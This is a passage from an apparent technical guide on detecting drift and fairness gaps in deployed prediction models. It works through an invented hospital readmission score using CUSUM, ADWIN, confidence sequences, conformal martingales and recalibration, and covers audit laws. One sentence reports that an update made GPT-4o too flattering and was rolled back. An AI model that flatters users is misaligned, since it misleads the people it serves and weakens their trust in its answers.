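| Average predictive value | Known chances of each option, above zero for every patient | An initial period to learn how clinicians choose; some chance of each option for every kind of patient; records of everything that affects both choice and outcome |
| Predictive value in each group | The same, plus a starting value for each group | The same, plus a starting value for each group |
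| Over-confident risks | No further assumption about who gets which option | Records of everything that affects both choice and outcome; no initial period |

The check for over-confidence requires no weights because it compares each patient's outcome with the prediction for the option the patient actually received.

Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden change in patients' risk under 12 sets of conditions. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect the change when risk changed for everyone, but among the slowest in some other cases. Of the methods that allowed for treatment, the check for over-confidence consistently detected the change best. Random assignment sped up detection when risk had changed for patients with appointments, but slowed it when risk had changed for those without, because it left fewer patients in that larger group.

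They conclude that checking ordinary records for over-confidence is a reasonable choice for this model, though the hospital may need to recalibrate it first. Otherwise an alarm might only reveal an error that was there from the start. The simulations did not test what happens if clinicians act on information missing from the records, as they may well do in practice.

The method also measures only the accuracy of the predictions. To learn whether the whole system helps patients, a hospital would need a different experiment, perhaps showing the scores to a random half of its clinicians. Feng and colleagues also suggest newer designs, including studies that combine random assignment with ordinary records, and trials that randomly encourage a treatment without requiring it. In 2025, participants in the workshops asked how closer links between monitoring and intervention affect the detection of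 drift, which was still an open question.

### How often to check

Participants also asked whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous, and whether dates or events should prompt a check. Legislators have tried both.

New York City's Local Law 144 schedules audits by date. Employers may use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, as *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains. This rule doesn't guarantee that tools are checked every year. Enforcement began in July 2023, and in December 2025 the State Comptroller found it "ineffective", partly because the department's reviews of compliance were inaccurate, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports.

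A year is also a long time between audits for many systems. If readmissions in group B doubled the day after an audit, about 1,200 more patients than predicted would be readmitted before the next one. If the rate doubled only in the final month, the O:E ratio for the whole year would be 1,300/1,200, or 1.08, so the audit could miss the change. A model that gets a new version every five hours, as Cursor's Composer sometimes does, could go through about 1,750 versions between audits.

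The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required businesses that use AI for important decisions, such as lending or hiring, to assess the AI's impact at least once a year and also within 90 days of a deliberate change that created a new, foreseeable risk of discrimination. Changes that came from continued learning did not count if they were planned for in the first assessment and included in the technical documentation. This exemption meant that a system that learns every day would not have needed a new assessment every day, but it relied heavily on the original plan. The 90-day rule also covered only changes to the system, so it would never have applied in the invented hospital, where the model stays fixed and the patients' circumstances change.

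According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), the act never took effect, and its replacement applies from 1 January 2027. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires developers to tell the businesses that use their systems about any update likely to affect performance materially, including a change to the model's parameters. The privacy advocacy group EPIC points out in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new law drops the duty to assess impact. Businesses will be told when a system has changed, but this law won't require them to assess the effects. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them in use.

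Checks prompted by events make better use of effort, and Liu's housing study supports them. But they work only for events that someone has thought to watch for, so a team also needs a fixed limit on how long it can go without looking. The invented hospital might use this schedule:

| When | What staff check |
|---|---|
| Every day | Missing or impossible inputs, and sudden changes in scores |
| Every week | Readmissions in each group, among patients discharged at least 30 days ago |
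| Every month | Group B's readmissions over the latest two months with complete outcomes |
| After a new model version, a software change, a clinic closure or a change in who gets a score | The measures that the change could affect, in each group |
| Every year | Whether the groups, measures and tolerances still suit the way staff use the score |

Checking group B's outcomes daily would add little, because about 33 of its patients leave hospital each day and only about three of them would normally come back. A week's discharges, about 230, are enough to reveal a rise to about 16% in the share who come back, and the two-month window can detect smaller rises. Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm, so the schedule and the alarm rule have to be chosen together.

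## Telling a real change from chance

Suppose the model at the invented hospital predicts 100 readmissions in group B one month, and 115 patients come back. The true rate may have risen, but if it is still 10%, chance would produce a count at least that high about one month in sixteen. An alarm rule specifies when staff should investigate.

A sensitive rule wastes time on false alarms, but a stricter one lets more patients come to harm before anyone investigates. Statisticians measure false alarms by the average run length, which is the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. They measure how long a rule takes to detect a real change by the average detection delay. Making a given rule stricter lengthens both. Large changes can be detected faster and with fewer false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) analyses a setting in which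 the expected delay is shorter the more the change worsens the model's predictions.

### Adding up small excesses

A rise from 10% to 12% in group B means about 20 extra readmissions a month, which is hard to distinguish from chance in one month but not over several. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) carries the evidence forward. Let xₜ be the amount by which month t's readmission rate exceeds the prediction, divided by its standard error. Then

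Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ > h

The sum starts at zero. Subtracting the allowance k stops ordinary variation from accumulating, and the floor at zero stops a run of good months from cancelling later bad ones.

With k = 0.5 and h = 4, a two-point rise in group B sets off the alarm in the third month. Group B's standard error is 0.95 percentage points a month, so the rise makes xₜ about 2.1 on average and adds about 1.6 to the sum each month, taking it to 1.6, 3.2 and then 4.8. Group A's standard error is 0.32 points, so the same rise adds 5.8 and sets off the alarm in the first month. In the example itself, group B's doubling sets off its alarm in the first month, and group A's rise to 11% sets off its alarm in the second. These times exclude the 30-day wait for outcomes.

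Real months vary around these averages. The table gives approximate results for group B with k = 0.5.

| Alarm limit h | Average time until a false alarm | Average delay after a rise to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 years | 1.9 months |
| 3 | 10 years | 2.6 months |
| 4 | 28 years | 3.2 months |
| 5 | 78 years | 3.8 months |

Each extra 0.6 months of delay roughly triples the time between false alarms, which is a favourable trade-off. CUSUM with h = 5 raises false alarms less often and catches the same rise sooner than a rule that tests each month alone and requires an excess of three standard errors. That rule would raise a false alarm about every 60 years and take about five months to catch the rise.

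With the same k in both groups, a rise to 10.5% in group A adds 1.1 a month and sets off the alarm in the fourth month, even though the hospital has decided that a rise this small doesn't matter. Staff can avoid this by setting k for each group at half the rise that matters, about 1.1 for group B and 3.2 for group A, and then choosing a new h for each.

### A window that adjusts its own length

CUSUM needs a baseline and a rough idea of the change to look for. Adaptive windowing (ADWIN), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, needs neither. It keeps a window of recent results and works as follows:

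1. Add the newest result to the window.
2. Cut the window into an older and a newer part, at many different points in turn, and compare the two averages each time.
3. If the averages at any cut differ by more than a threshold, report a change and drop the oldest results.
4. Repeat the comparison until no cut exceeds the threshold, then wait for the next result.

The window therefore grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change. In the simplest version, for results between 0 and 1, the threshold is

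ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of results in the older and newer parts, n is their total, and δ is the upper limit on the chance of a false alarm at each step.

Suppose the window holds 6,000 patients from group B with a readmission rate of 10%, and δ is 0.002. If the rate doubles, ADWIN needs about 950 more patients, or nearly a month of discharges, to detect the change. If the rate rises to 12%, ADWIN would not be expected to detect the change however long it lasted, because with only 6,000 older cases the threshold can't fall below 3.7 percentage points. Common implementations use a tighter threshold based on the variance of the results, which detects changes sooner but relies on an approximation.

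After an alarm, the window contains mostly cases from the new conditions, which are useful for updating the model. Davis and colleagues used ADWIN this way with their surgical models. But the window no longer reflects the rate the model had when the hospital approved it, so staff still need a separate comparison with that original baseline.

### Why daily significance tests mislead

An ordinary significance test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if staff run it once, on a sample of a size fixed beforehand. If they test each month's patients separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If they instead pool all the data so far and test every day, the errors accumulate more slowly because successive results are similar, but the chance is still about 37% after 100 days. It keeps rising towards 100%, because a random average checked indefinitely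 will eventually move outside any fixed number of standard errors.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated this with simulated data in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They set a false-alarm rate of 10% and recalculated an ordinary confidence bound as up to 1,000 results arrived. The share of runs with a false alarm soon passed 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the planned tests keeps the overall rate within 10% but makes each test much less able to detect a real change, because the calculation ignores how much the tests overlap.

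A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each moment, built so that with, say, 95% probability they all contain the true value. Staff can look as often as they like and stop whenever they like without losing that guarantee. However, the interval at any one moment is wider than an ordinary confidence interval would be.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also change the question from whether anything has shifted to whether the model has become worse by more than a tolerance. Their rule raises an alarm when

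lower bound on current error > upper bound on original error + tolerance

For example, a model that misclassified 10% of its test cases might have an upper bound of 12.5% on its error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm goes off when the lower bound on its error rate in use passes 17.5%. In a trial on images of handwritten digits, shifting the digit consistently set off the alarm, though a person would hardly notice the difference. Some corruptions that looked worse did little harm to the model's accuracy and did not set off the alarm.

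The method needs true outcomes, though they may arrive late. When conditions keep changing, it tracks the average error since monitoring began, which dilutes a recent problem. If group B's rate doubled after a year at 10%, the average would take three months to reach 12%. To remedy this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does.

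### Betting that something has changed

Some of the best confidence sequences come from tests that resemble gambling. In one such test, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that each patient in group B will be readmitted. The money doubles if the patient is readmitted and falls to 8/9 of its value if not. At a readmission rate of 10%, the game is fair, since 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. At 20%, the money typically grows by 4.5% per patient and reaches $100 after about 100 patients, or three days of discharges.

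In a fair game, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at $100 and come out ahead on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This result is called Ville's inequality, and it holds however often anyone checks the gambler's money. Mathematicians call the gambler's money in such a game a martingale.

A conformal martingale applies the betting idea without a known baseline rate. It scores how strange each new case is, for example by the size of the prediction error, and records p, the share of cases so far that are at least as strange. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler bets that p will be low (or high) more often than expected by chance. One simple bet multiplies the money by 1.5 − p after each case. If p were 0.3 every time, $1 would grow to more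 than $100 after 26 cases.

During a long quiet period, losing bets use up the gambler's money. After one month at 10%, the gambler in the hospital example would be almost broke and would need about 25 days of doubled readmissions to get back to $1. The usual solution is to start a new gambler with $1 at every case and raise an alarm when their combined money reaches a limit c. This weakens the guarantee from a cap on the chance of ever having a false alarm to an average run length of at least c cases.

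An average run length does not show how often false alarms come early. If a rule gives a false alarm immediately half the time and after 40,000 cases the other half, its average run length is about 20,000 cases. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore adds limits on false alarms by fixed dates. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves such a limit for detectors of this restarting kind: the chance of a false alarm within the first m cases is at most m/c. With c = 20,000, the chance is at most 5% over the first 1,000 cases. With the detector in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026), teams can limit the chance of ever having a false alarm by keeping the total of the starting stakes to at most $1, or control the average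 run length by allowing every starting stake to be $1.

An ordinary conformal martingale reacts to harmless changes as well as harmful ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by running two monitors. One tracks only the inputs. When it detects a new mix of cases, the system gives past cases that resemble the new ones more weight in the main monitor's comparison. An alarm from the main monitor alone suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, as in group B. Alarms from both suggest that the new cases are too different from the old ones for reweighting to work. In a test on medical spending data, where a shift in the inputs left the predictions as reliable as before, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm and WATCH did not.

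Prinster and colleagues also measured how many cases each method needed to detect a harmful change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. They averaged the results of 200 runs and limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

| Data | WATCH | Ordinary conformal martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas's error tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
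| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Both martingales were more than three times as fast as tracking the errors directly. The ordinary martingale was just as fast as WATCH, so the speed comes from betting on ranks. WATCH's contribution is to avoid needless alarms. When the methods instead had to meet an average run length of 20,000, the advantage over the faster version of error tracking shrank to 102 cases against 111 on the spending data and disappeared on the bicycle data.

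### When the same data count twice

The martingale's guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that if nothing has changed, every ordering of the cases is equally likely. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this assumption fails for models that forecast the next 96 values of a series, such as electricity use, and make a new forecast at every step. Each forecast is scored against 95 of the same true values as the one before it, so one unusual value affects the error scores of 96 forecasts in a row.

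In a simulation where nothing had changed and the monitor knew the true model, it raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when outcomes were independent, in line with the 5% limit. When outcomes overlapped, it raised a false alarm in 58 or 59 of the 60 runs. Using only every 96th forecast restored the 5% guarantee.

Staff at the invented hospital could make the same mistake. Each month they check group B using the latest two months of data, so consecutive results share half their patients. If they entered those results into a CUSUM, it would count each patient twice and raise more false alarms. They should enter only each month's new patients.

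Han and colleagues also found that monitoring the errors of a model that keeps learning can miss a change. Their adapter, a small model that corrects the forecasts, adjusted to a lasting change within 96 steps, so its errors looked normal again. The errors of the original, frozen model stayed high. A team with a continuously learning system should therefore also run a frozen copy on the same inputs and monitor the errors of both.

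### Monitors for fairness gaps

A monitor can track the gap between groups directly. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that read a stream of events, such as loan applications and decisions, and update an interval estimate of the gap after each one. The method assumes that the system is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next event depends only on the present state, and that these probabilities are unknown but fixed.

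They offer two guarantees. A pointwise interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value at any one moment, while a uniform interval has a 95% probability of containing it at every moment. By their formulas, 1,000 cases from each group are enough to estimate the gap in approval rates to within 8.6 percentage points for one check, but only to within 19 points for unlimited checks. A margin of 5 points requires about 3,000 cases from each group for one check, which would take 3 months to collect in group B, and about 15,000 for unlimited checks, which would take 15 months. These bounds are cautious because they hold whatever the approval rates are.

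Each update took 13 to 54 millionths of a second on a 2017 laptop, so computing time is no obstacle. Monitoring is harder when the monitor can't observe everything that affects the decisions, such as applicants' credit scores, because it then also needs an upper limit on how long the system's starting state keeps affecting its behaviour. With the cautious limit that Henzinger and colleagues used for their lending example, narrowing the margin of error for the gap in approval rates to 0.1 would take about a trillion observations.

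Because these monitors assume fixed probabilities, they are also better at establishing whether a system is fair than at detecting fairness drift. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) handles changing populations and estimates how fair a system is now rather than how fair it has been on average. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner point out in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) that no monitor can cope with every kind of change. A team has to state how it expects conditions to change and choose a monitor accordingly.

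CUSUM has fewer requirements. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied it to 21 model-dataset pairs, from criminal justice to student grades, after adjusting each model's cut-offs to equalise the rates of positive predictions. The running total grew whenever the gap between the highest and lowest rates exceeded 0.11 (a limit of 0.1 plus an allowance of 0.01), and an alarm sounded when the total passed 0.1. Narla then simulated a relapse that undid 60% of each adjustment.

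Nine models set off the alarm within two steps, because the adjustment had never brought their gap below 0.1. Five others had met that limit and set off the alarm seven or eight steps into the relapse. The other seven never set it off. The gap in one of those reached 0.13, but too late for the excess to add up to an alarm before the simulation ended.

Since Narla fixed the size of each relapse, the test doesn't show how often fairness drifts in practice. But its results include an example of how very small groups can cause a misleading alarm. One income model had a gap of 0.373, which fell to 0.078, below the limit, when groups of fewer than 30 people in the test data were excluded. A minimum group size would have prevented that alarm, but it would also leave the smallest groups unmonitored, so staff would have to review their cases by hand.

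### The cost of watching many groups

Suppose a hospital runs 20 independent monitors, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in a month. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 91%. The chance is usually somewhat lower when the monitors cover overlapping groups, such as women and women over 70, because those monitors tend to raise false alarms together.

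The simplest correction divides the 1% among the monitors, which leaves each with 0.05%. This keeps the total at or below 1% even if the groups overlap, but each monitor then requires an excess of 3.3 standard errors instead of 2.3. Staff would need about 2,440 patients instead of 1,220, or ten weeks instead of five, to have an even chance of detecting a rise to 12% in group B. With betting monitors, each gambler must reach $2,000 instead of $100 for the same protection, which takes only about 65% more cases.

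Staff can also wait to act on an alarm until the next month's patients set off the same monitor. A false alarm then has to happen twice in a row before staff act on it, and the chance that any given month completes such a pair is about 0.2% across all 20 monitors. Waiting delays the response to a real change by a month, so this approach suits follow-up calls better than decisions about emergency treatment.

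### Choosing a rule and testing it

| Rule | What it needs | What it limits | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | A baseline and the size of change that matters | How often false alarms occur, on average | Small, lasting changes in a measure that staff already track |
| ADWIN | Plenty of cases | The chance of a false alarm at each step | Large streams, and choosing recent data for an update |
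| Confidence sequence | Outcomes and a tolerance | The chance of ever having a false alarm | Deciding whether harm has passed an agreed limit |
| Conformal martingale | Exchangeable cases | The chance of ever having a false alarm | Changes that nobody has specified in advance |

A separate CUSUM for each group is a sensible choice at the invented hospital, because the staff know the predicted rate and have agreed that a two-point rise matters. General tests for any difference between old and new data are less suitable there. Leest and colleagues report that engineers find such tests raise too many alerts, and with 9,000 patients a month in group A, the tests would flag even trivial differences.

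Whatever the rule, its published guarantee assumes tidier data than a hospital has. Staff can test it on their own records by inserting a change of known size:

1. Take a past period in which reviewers found no problem, such as 24 months of group B. Use half the months to set the alarm limit and keep the other half for the final test.
2. Build several hundred artificial histories by drawing whole months at random from the first half. Run the rule on each and count the false alarms.
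3. Insert the change. To raise the rate from 10% to 12%, pick a starting month and mark as readmitted a random 20 of the roughly 900 patients a month who did not come back.
4. Record how long the rule takes to raise an alarm, including the wait for outcomes. Look at the slowest tenth of the runs as well as the average.
5. Repeat with a gradual rise, a rise confined to one clinic, and a harmless change in the mix of patients.
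6. Adjust the limit, then run the rule once on the months kept aside.

The artificial histories are needed because real ones are too short. Even if a rule raised no false alarms in 24 real months, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 12% a month. The months kept aside guard against a limit that suits only the data used to set it. *KAISEN* tested a CUSUM on fairness gaps in simulated patients across 16 diseases, and the errors depended far more on which random sample of patients the monitor followed than on the disease. All 27 false alarms came from some of the samples, and 7 of the 8 missed changes came from other samples. A hospital that borrows another's alarm limit should therefore repeat the test with its own patients.

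## Recalibrating, retraining or switching off

An alarm shows that a measure has moved, but not why. The cause matters because the remedy for one fault can make another worse. For example, if a laboratory's results start arriving in the wrong units and the team retrains the model on them, the model will go wrong again when someone corrects the units. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as an option to consider after a root-cause investigation, not as an automatic response to every shift.

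### Finding the cause

| Cause | Signs that point to it | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Broken data feed | A jump on a single date, in one input or at one site | Compare the model's inputs with the original records of 20 patients |
| Changed population | The mix of cases moves, but each kind of patient fares as before | Recalculate the results for the original kinds of patients |
| Changed relation | Similar patients now have different outcomes | Compare outcomes at the same score, before and after |
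| Feedback loop | Errors cluster among patients whom staff treated because of the score | Compare treated and untreated patients with the same score, allowing for how doctors chose |

The data feed is the first thing to check because the check is quick and a fault there can look like any of the other three causes. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives hospitals a checklist of such causes, and its supplement adds worked cases. One model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly lost accuracy when new data-management software recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Changing how the data entered the model fixed the problem.

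The meaning of a recorded outcome can also change. After US authorities introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the reported death rate among sepsis patients fell. A model that predicted sepsis would have seemed to underestimate the risk, and recalibrating it would have fitted it to the new billing rules.

Plausible guesses about the cause can be wrong. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) examined a model that predicts hospital deaths, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Two hospitals had switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage. The switch caused no detectable data shift, though it seems an obvious source of trouble. At another hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, which did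 cause shifts, and the model became worse at ranking patients with respiratory disease.

Arithmetic can separate the effect of a changed population from that of a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. In an invented example, a model errs on 10% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. With equal numbers of each, its overall error rate is 15%. Later, 70% of patients are older and the overall error rate is 22%. If the error rate within each group had stayed the same, the new mix would have produced an overall rate of 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%. The new mix therefore explains 2 percentage points of the rise, and a changed relation explains the other 5.

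Singh and colleagues apply this split to subgroups. Staff choose the smallest subgroup and the smallest decline that would matter. The method then tests whether either part of the split exceeds that decline in any subgroup of at least that size, and if so, which variables could explain it. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) presents a method that looks for a small set of inputs behind a changed relation. It did much better than older methods on partly artificial data with known answers. Neither method can identify a cause that the hospital doesn't record.

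At the invented hospital, the groups are still in a nine-to-one ratio and the scores haven't changed, but patients with the same score are readmitted more often. If the records match the inputs, the relation between inputs and readmission has changed. A feedback loop is an unlikely explanation, since follow-up calls should reduce readmissions.

### Seven responses

Most corrections to a risk score use log-odds. For a risk p, the log-odds are logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and −2.197 at 10%. Working in log-odds keeps every corrected risk between 0 and 100%.

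| Response | What changes | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Nothing | Enough outcomes to show that the change is harmless | Harm continues if the diagnosis is wrong |
| Shift the intercept | Everyone's log-odds, by the same amount | A modest number of recent outcomes | Particular groups or risk levels stay wrong |
| Refit intercept and slope | The level and spread of the risks | Outcomes across a wide range of scores | Poor ranking stays poor |
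| Flexible recalibration | Each old risk, along a fitted curve | Many outcomes at every level of risk | The curve follows chance where cases are few |
| Retrain | The whole model | Often hundreds of events, with trustworthy outcomes | The model learns noise, or its own effects |
| Restore an earlier version | The whole model | A stored version that still works with current data | It can't undo a change in the world |
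| Switch off | The system's use | A working fallback | Patients lose any benefit the system gave |

Leaving a model alone can be the best choice even when conditions are changing. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* compared three ways of updating a model of death from COVID-19, and none did best throughout. At the second of three evaluations, the original model ranked patients better than any refitted version, and in the last period its average predictions needed the least correction.

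The two simplest corrections fit into one formula:

logit p′ = a + b logit p

Here p is the old risk and p′ the new one. Shifting the intercept means estimating a and keeping b at 1. Refitting the slope means estimating b as well, which helps when predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a 5% risk and 100 patients a 50% risk, and 20 of the first group and 40 of the second have the outcome. The model predicted 60 outcomes and 60 occurred, so the O:E ratio is 1 and an intercept shift would do nothing. But the observed rates are 10% and 40%. Setting a = −0.41 and b = 0.61 corrects both, and moves a prediction of 20% to 22%.

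Neither correction can improve the ranking of patients, as long as b is positive. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* reports the results of each step for a model of complications after lung surgery. Shifting the intercept from −2.465 to −3.119 roughly halved every patient's odds. Refitting the slope multiplied every coefficient by 1.34. Refitting the coefficients separately reversed the one for open-chest surgery, which now multiplied the odds of complications by 0.4 instead of 1.6. The AUC rose only from 0.694 to 0.703, well within the margin of error, so there is little reason to trust the reversal.

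*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) shows the danger of refitting with too few cases. The study updated a model of death within a year of a lung transplant every quarter from 2010 to 2015, each time with about 456 patients and 60 deaths. It measured the spread of the predictions by the calibration slope, the value of b that would correct them, which is ideally 1. The slope was 0.76 after updates that shifted only the intercept and 0.77 after updates that also refitted the slope. After updates that refitted all 15 numbers in the model, it was 0.02, because having only four deaths per number made the predictions far too extreme. Using eight quarters of data for each of those full refits raised it to 0.76.

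The model that was never updated had a calibration slope of 0.79. Its main fault was that its predicted risks were too high overall, because the death rate had fallen from 17.8% in the original data to 13.2%. Changing one number corrected most of this error. In practice, updating would probably help less, because a hospital has to wait a year for each quarter's outcomes.

Using more data usually means including older data, so *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used the latest 2,000 patients as a compromise between sample size and recency. At the invented hospital, that window would cover six days and include only 200 patients from group B.

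Retraining can work well when a shift is large and there is plenty of outcome data. In the Toronto study, updating the model when the monitor detected a shift improved its performance during the pandemic. But *TRACE* (2026) warns that a model retrained on a new population can do worse on the original one, even if the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. And when a model's warnings lead to treatment that prevents the predicted outcomes, retraining can teach the model to treat those warnings as mistakes.

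When an update causes the problem, the natural response is to restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. This would not help the hypothetical hospital, because its model never changed.

### One shift for everyone

The invented hospital's overall readmission rate is now 11.9%, which has log-odds of −2.002. The log-odds of 10% are −2.197, so an intercept shift of −2.002 + 2.197 = 0.195 moves every prediction from 10% to 11.9%.

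| Group | Observed readmissions | Expected before | O:E before | Expected after | O:E after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 990 | 900 | 1.10 | 1,071 | 0.92 |
| B | 200 | 100 | 2.0 | 119 | 1.68 |
| All | 1,190 | 1,000 | 1.19 | 1,190 | 1.0 |

The overall ratio is now perfect, so a monitor that tracks only the total would stop raising alerts. The model now overestimates group A's readmissions, which it previously underestimated. Group B still has 81 more readmissions a month than the model predicts, and its ratio is still 1.82 times group A's.

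A more elaborate curve wouldn't help, because every patient has the same score and any correction that uses only the score would give them all the same new one. To separate the groups, the hospital needs information that the score doesn't contain. In less extreme cases, recalibrating for the whole population can narrow or widen a gap between groups, as Davis and colleagues found with their surgical models.

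### Group membership or a missing predictor

Group membership is the most obvious variable to recalibrate by. Shifting group A's log-odds by 0.106 and group B's by 0.811 gives predictions of 11% and 20%, which brings both observed-to-expected (O:E) ratios to 1.0. A month of data is enough to estimate group B's new rate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

However, group membership may only be a proxy for the real cause. Suppose some patients' local clinic has closed, and their risk is now 30%, while everyone else's is still 10%. If the closure affects half of group B and 5% of group A, it produces the observed rates of 20% in group B and 11% in group A.

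| Patients | Number | Real risk | Risk corrected by group | Risk with the closure as a predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clinic open | 8,550 | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| A, clinic closed | 450 | 30% | 11% | 30% |
| B, clinic open | 500 | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| B, clinic closed | 500 | 30% | 20% | 30% |

If nurses phone everyone whose predicted risk is above 15%, the group correction leads to 1,000 calls, half of them to patients whose risk hasn't changed. It also misses 450 high-risk patients in group A. With the closure as a predictor, the nurses make 950 calls and reach every high-risk patient. *Learning from drops* calls this kind of update model extension. Someone has to find the cause and record it for each patient. If the closure explained only part of the rise, a gap between the groups would remain.

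The law sometimes rules out correction by group. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. But in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a criminal risk score to take account of sex because this made the score more accurate. The invented hospital's options would depend on the country and on which trait, such as age or race, defined the groups.

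Supporters of using group membership argue that ignoring it treats people unequally. A patient in group B with a stated risk of 10% has a true risk of 20%, and may miss a call that an equally ill patient would get. Opponents reply that the correction judges individuals by their group, and that it may remain in use after its cause has gone and be mistaken for a biological fact. For example, common formulas for kidney function used to give Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood result, which could delay referral for a transplant. In 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a formula without race.

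Whether correcting a group's scores helps the group depends on what a higher score leads to. At the hospital it leads to a phone call, so more accurate scores help group B. A lender that made the same correction would charge the group more. Where the law allows it and a high score brings help, a group correction with an expiry date is a reasonable stopgap while staff look for the cause. Even a hospital that keeps group membership out of the model needs to record it so that staff can check whether the correction worked.

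### Systems that adjust after every case

Some systems adjust themselves too often for anyone to diagnose each change. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives a rule for systems that predict a range instead of a single value. For example, a model might predict a hospital stay of three to eight days, with the aim that 90% of such ranges contain the true value. The system sets the width of each range based on the sizes of its recent errors.

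Let α be the target miss rate, here 0.1, and αₜ the rate that the system uses to set the range for case t. The range is wide enough to have covered a share 1 − αₜ of recent errors. If the outcome falls outside the range, errₜ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Then

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

The step size γ controls how fast the system reacts. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005. Starting from α₁ = 0.1:

- The first outcome falls outside its range, so α₂ = 0.1 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.0955. The next range covers 90.45% of recent errors and is slightly wider.
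- The second outcome falls inside, so α₃ = 0.0955 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 0) = 0.096. The third range covers 90.4% and is slightly narrower.

One miss widens the range as much as nine hits narrow it, so the miss rate tends towards one in ten. Gibbs and Candès prove that, however the data change, the average miss rate over T cases differs from the target by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT) with these settings, or 181/T. This bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 after 10,000.

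The proof holds even for a useless model, because the range includes every possible value once αₜ falls below zero. A failing model may therefore produce wider ranges rather than more misses, so staff should monitor the width too. In a test on share prices, a fixed rule failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive rule's coverage stayed near 90%.

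The rule needs each outcome before the next case. A hospital that waits 30 days for each outcome would discharge another 10,000 patients before it learned the first result. Gibbs and Candès left delayed outcomes as an open problem.

The overall miss rate can also be on target while the rate in one group is far too high. Group B makes up 10% of the invented hospital's patients, so the ranges could miss every patient in group B and none in group A, and the overall miss rate would still be 10%, exactly on target. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) address this in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* by giving each group its own adjustable term. The width of the range for a woman over 70 depends on the sum of a term for women and a term for people over 70. A miss raises both terms and a hit lowers both. They prove that this controls the long-run miss rate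 in each group, provided the group appears often enough.

Their method still needs a step size, and one that suits a stable period can make it adapt too slowly after a shift. *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (Bharti, Pal and colleagues, 2026) replaces the step size with imaginary bets like those in the previous section, with one gambler for each group. In simulations with 50 groups, the new method reacted well to an abrupt shift and kept its ranges narrow. On real data from intensive care and the stock market, it fell 1 to 2 percentage points short of its target for the worst-served group.

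If errors were scaled between 0 and 1 and outcomes arrived without delay, their formula would put group B's average miss rate within about 7 percentage points of the target after a month and 2 percentage points after a year. This is also a long-run average, so it can hide a recent decline in performance.

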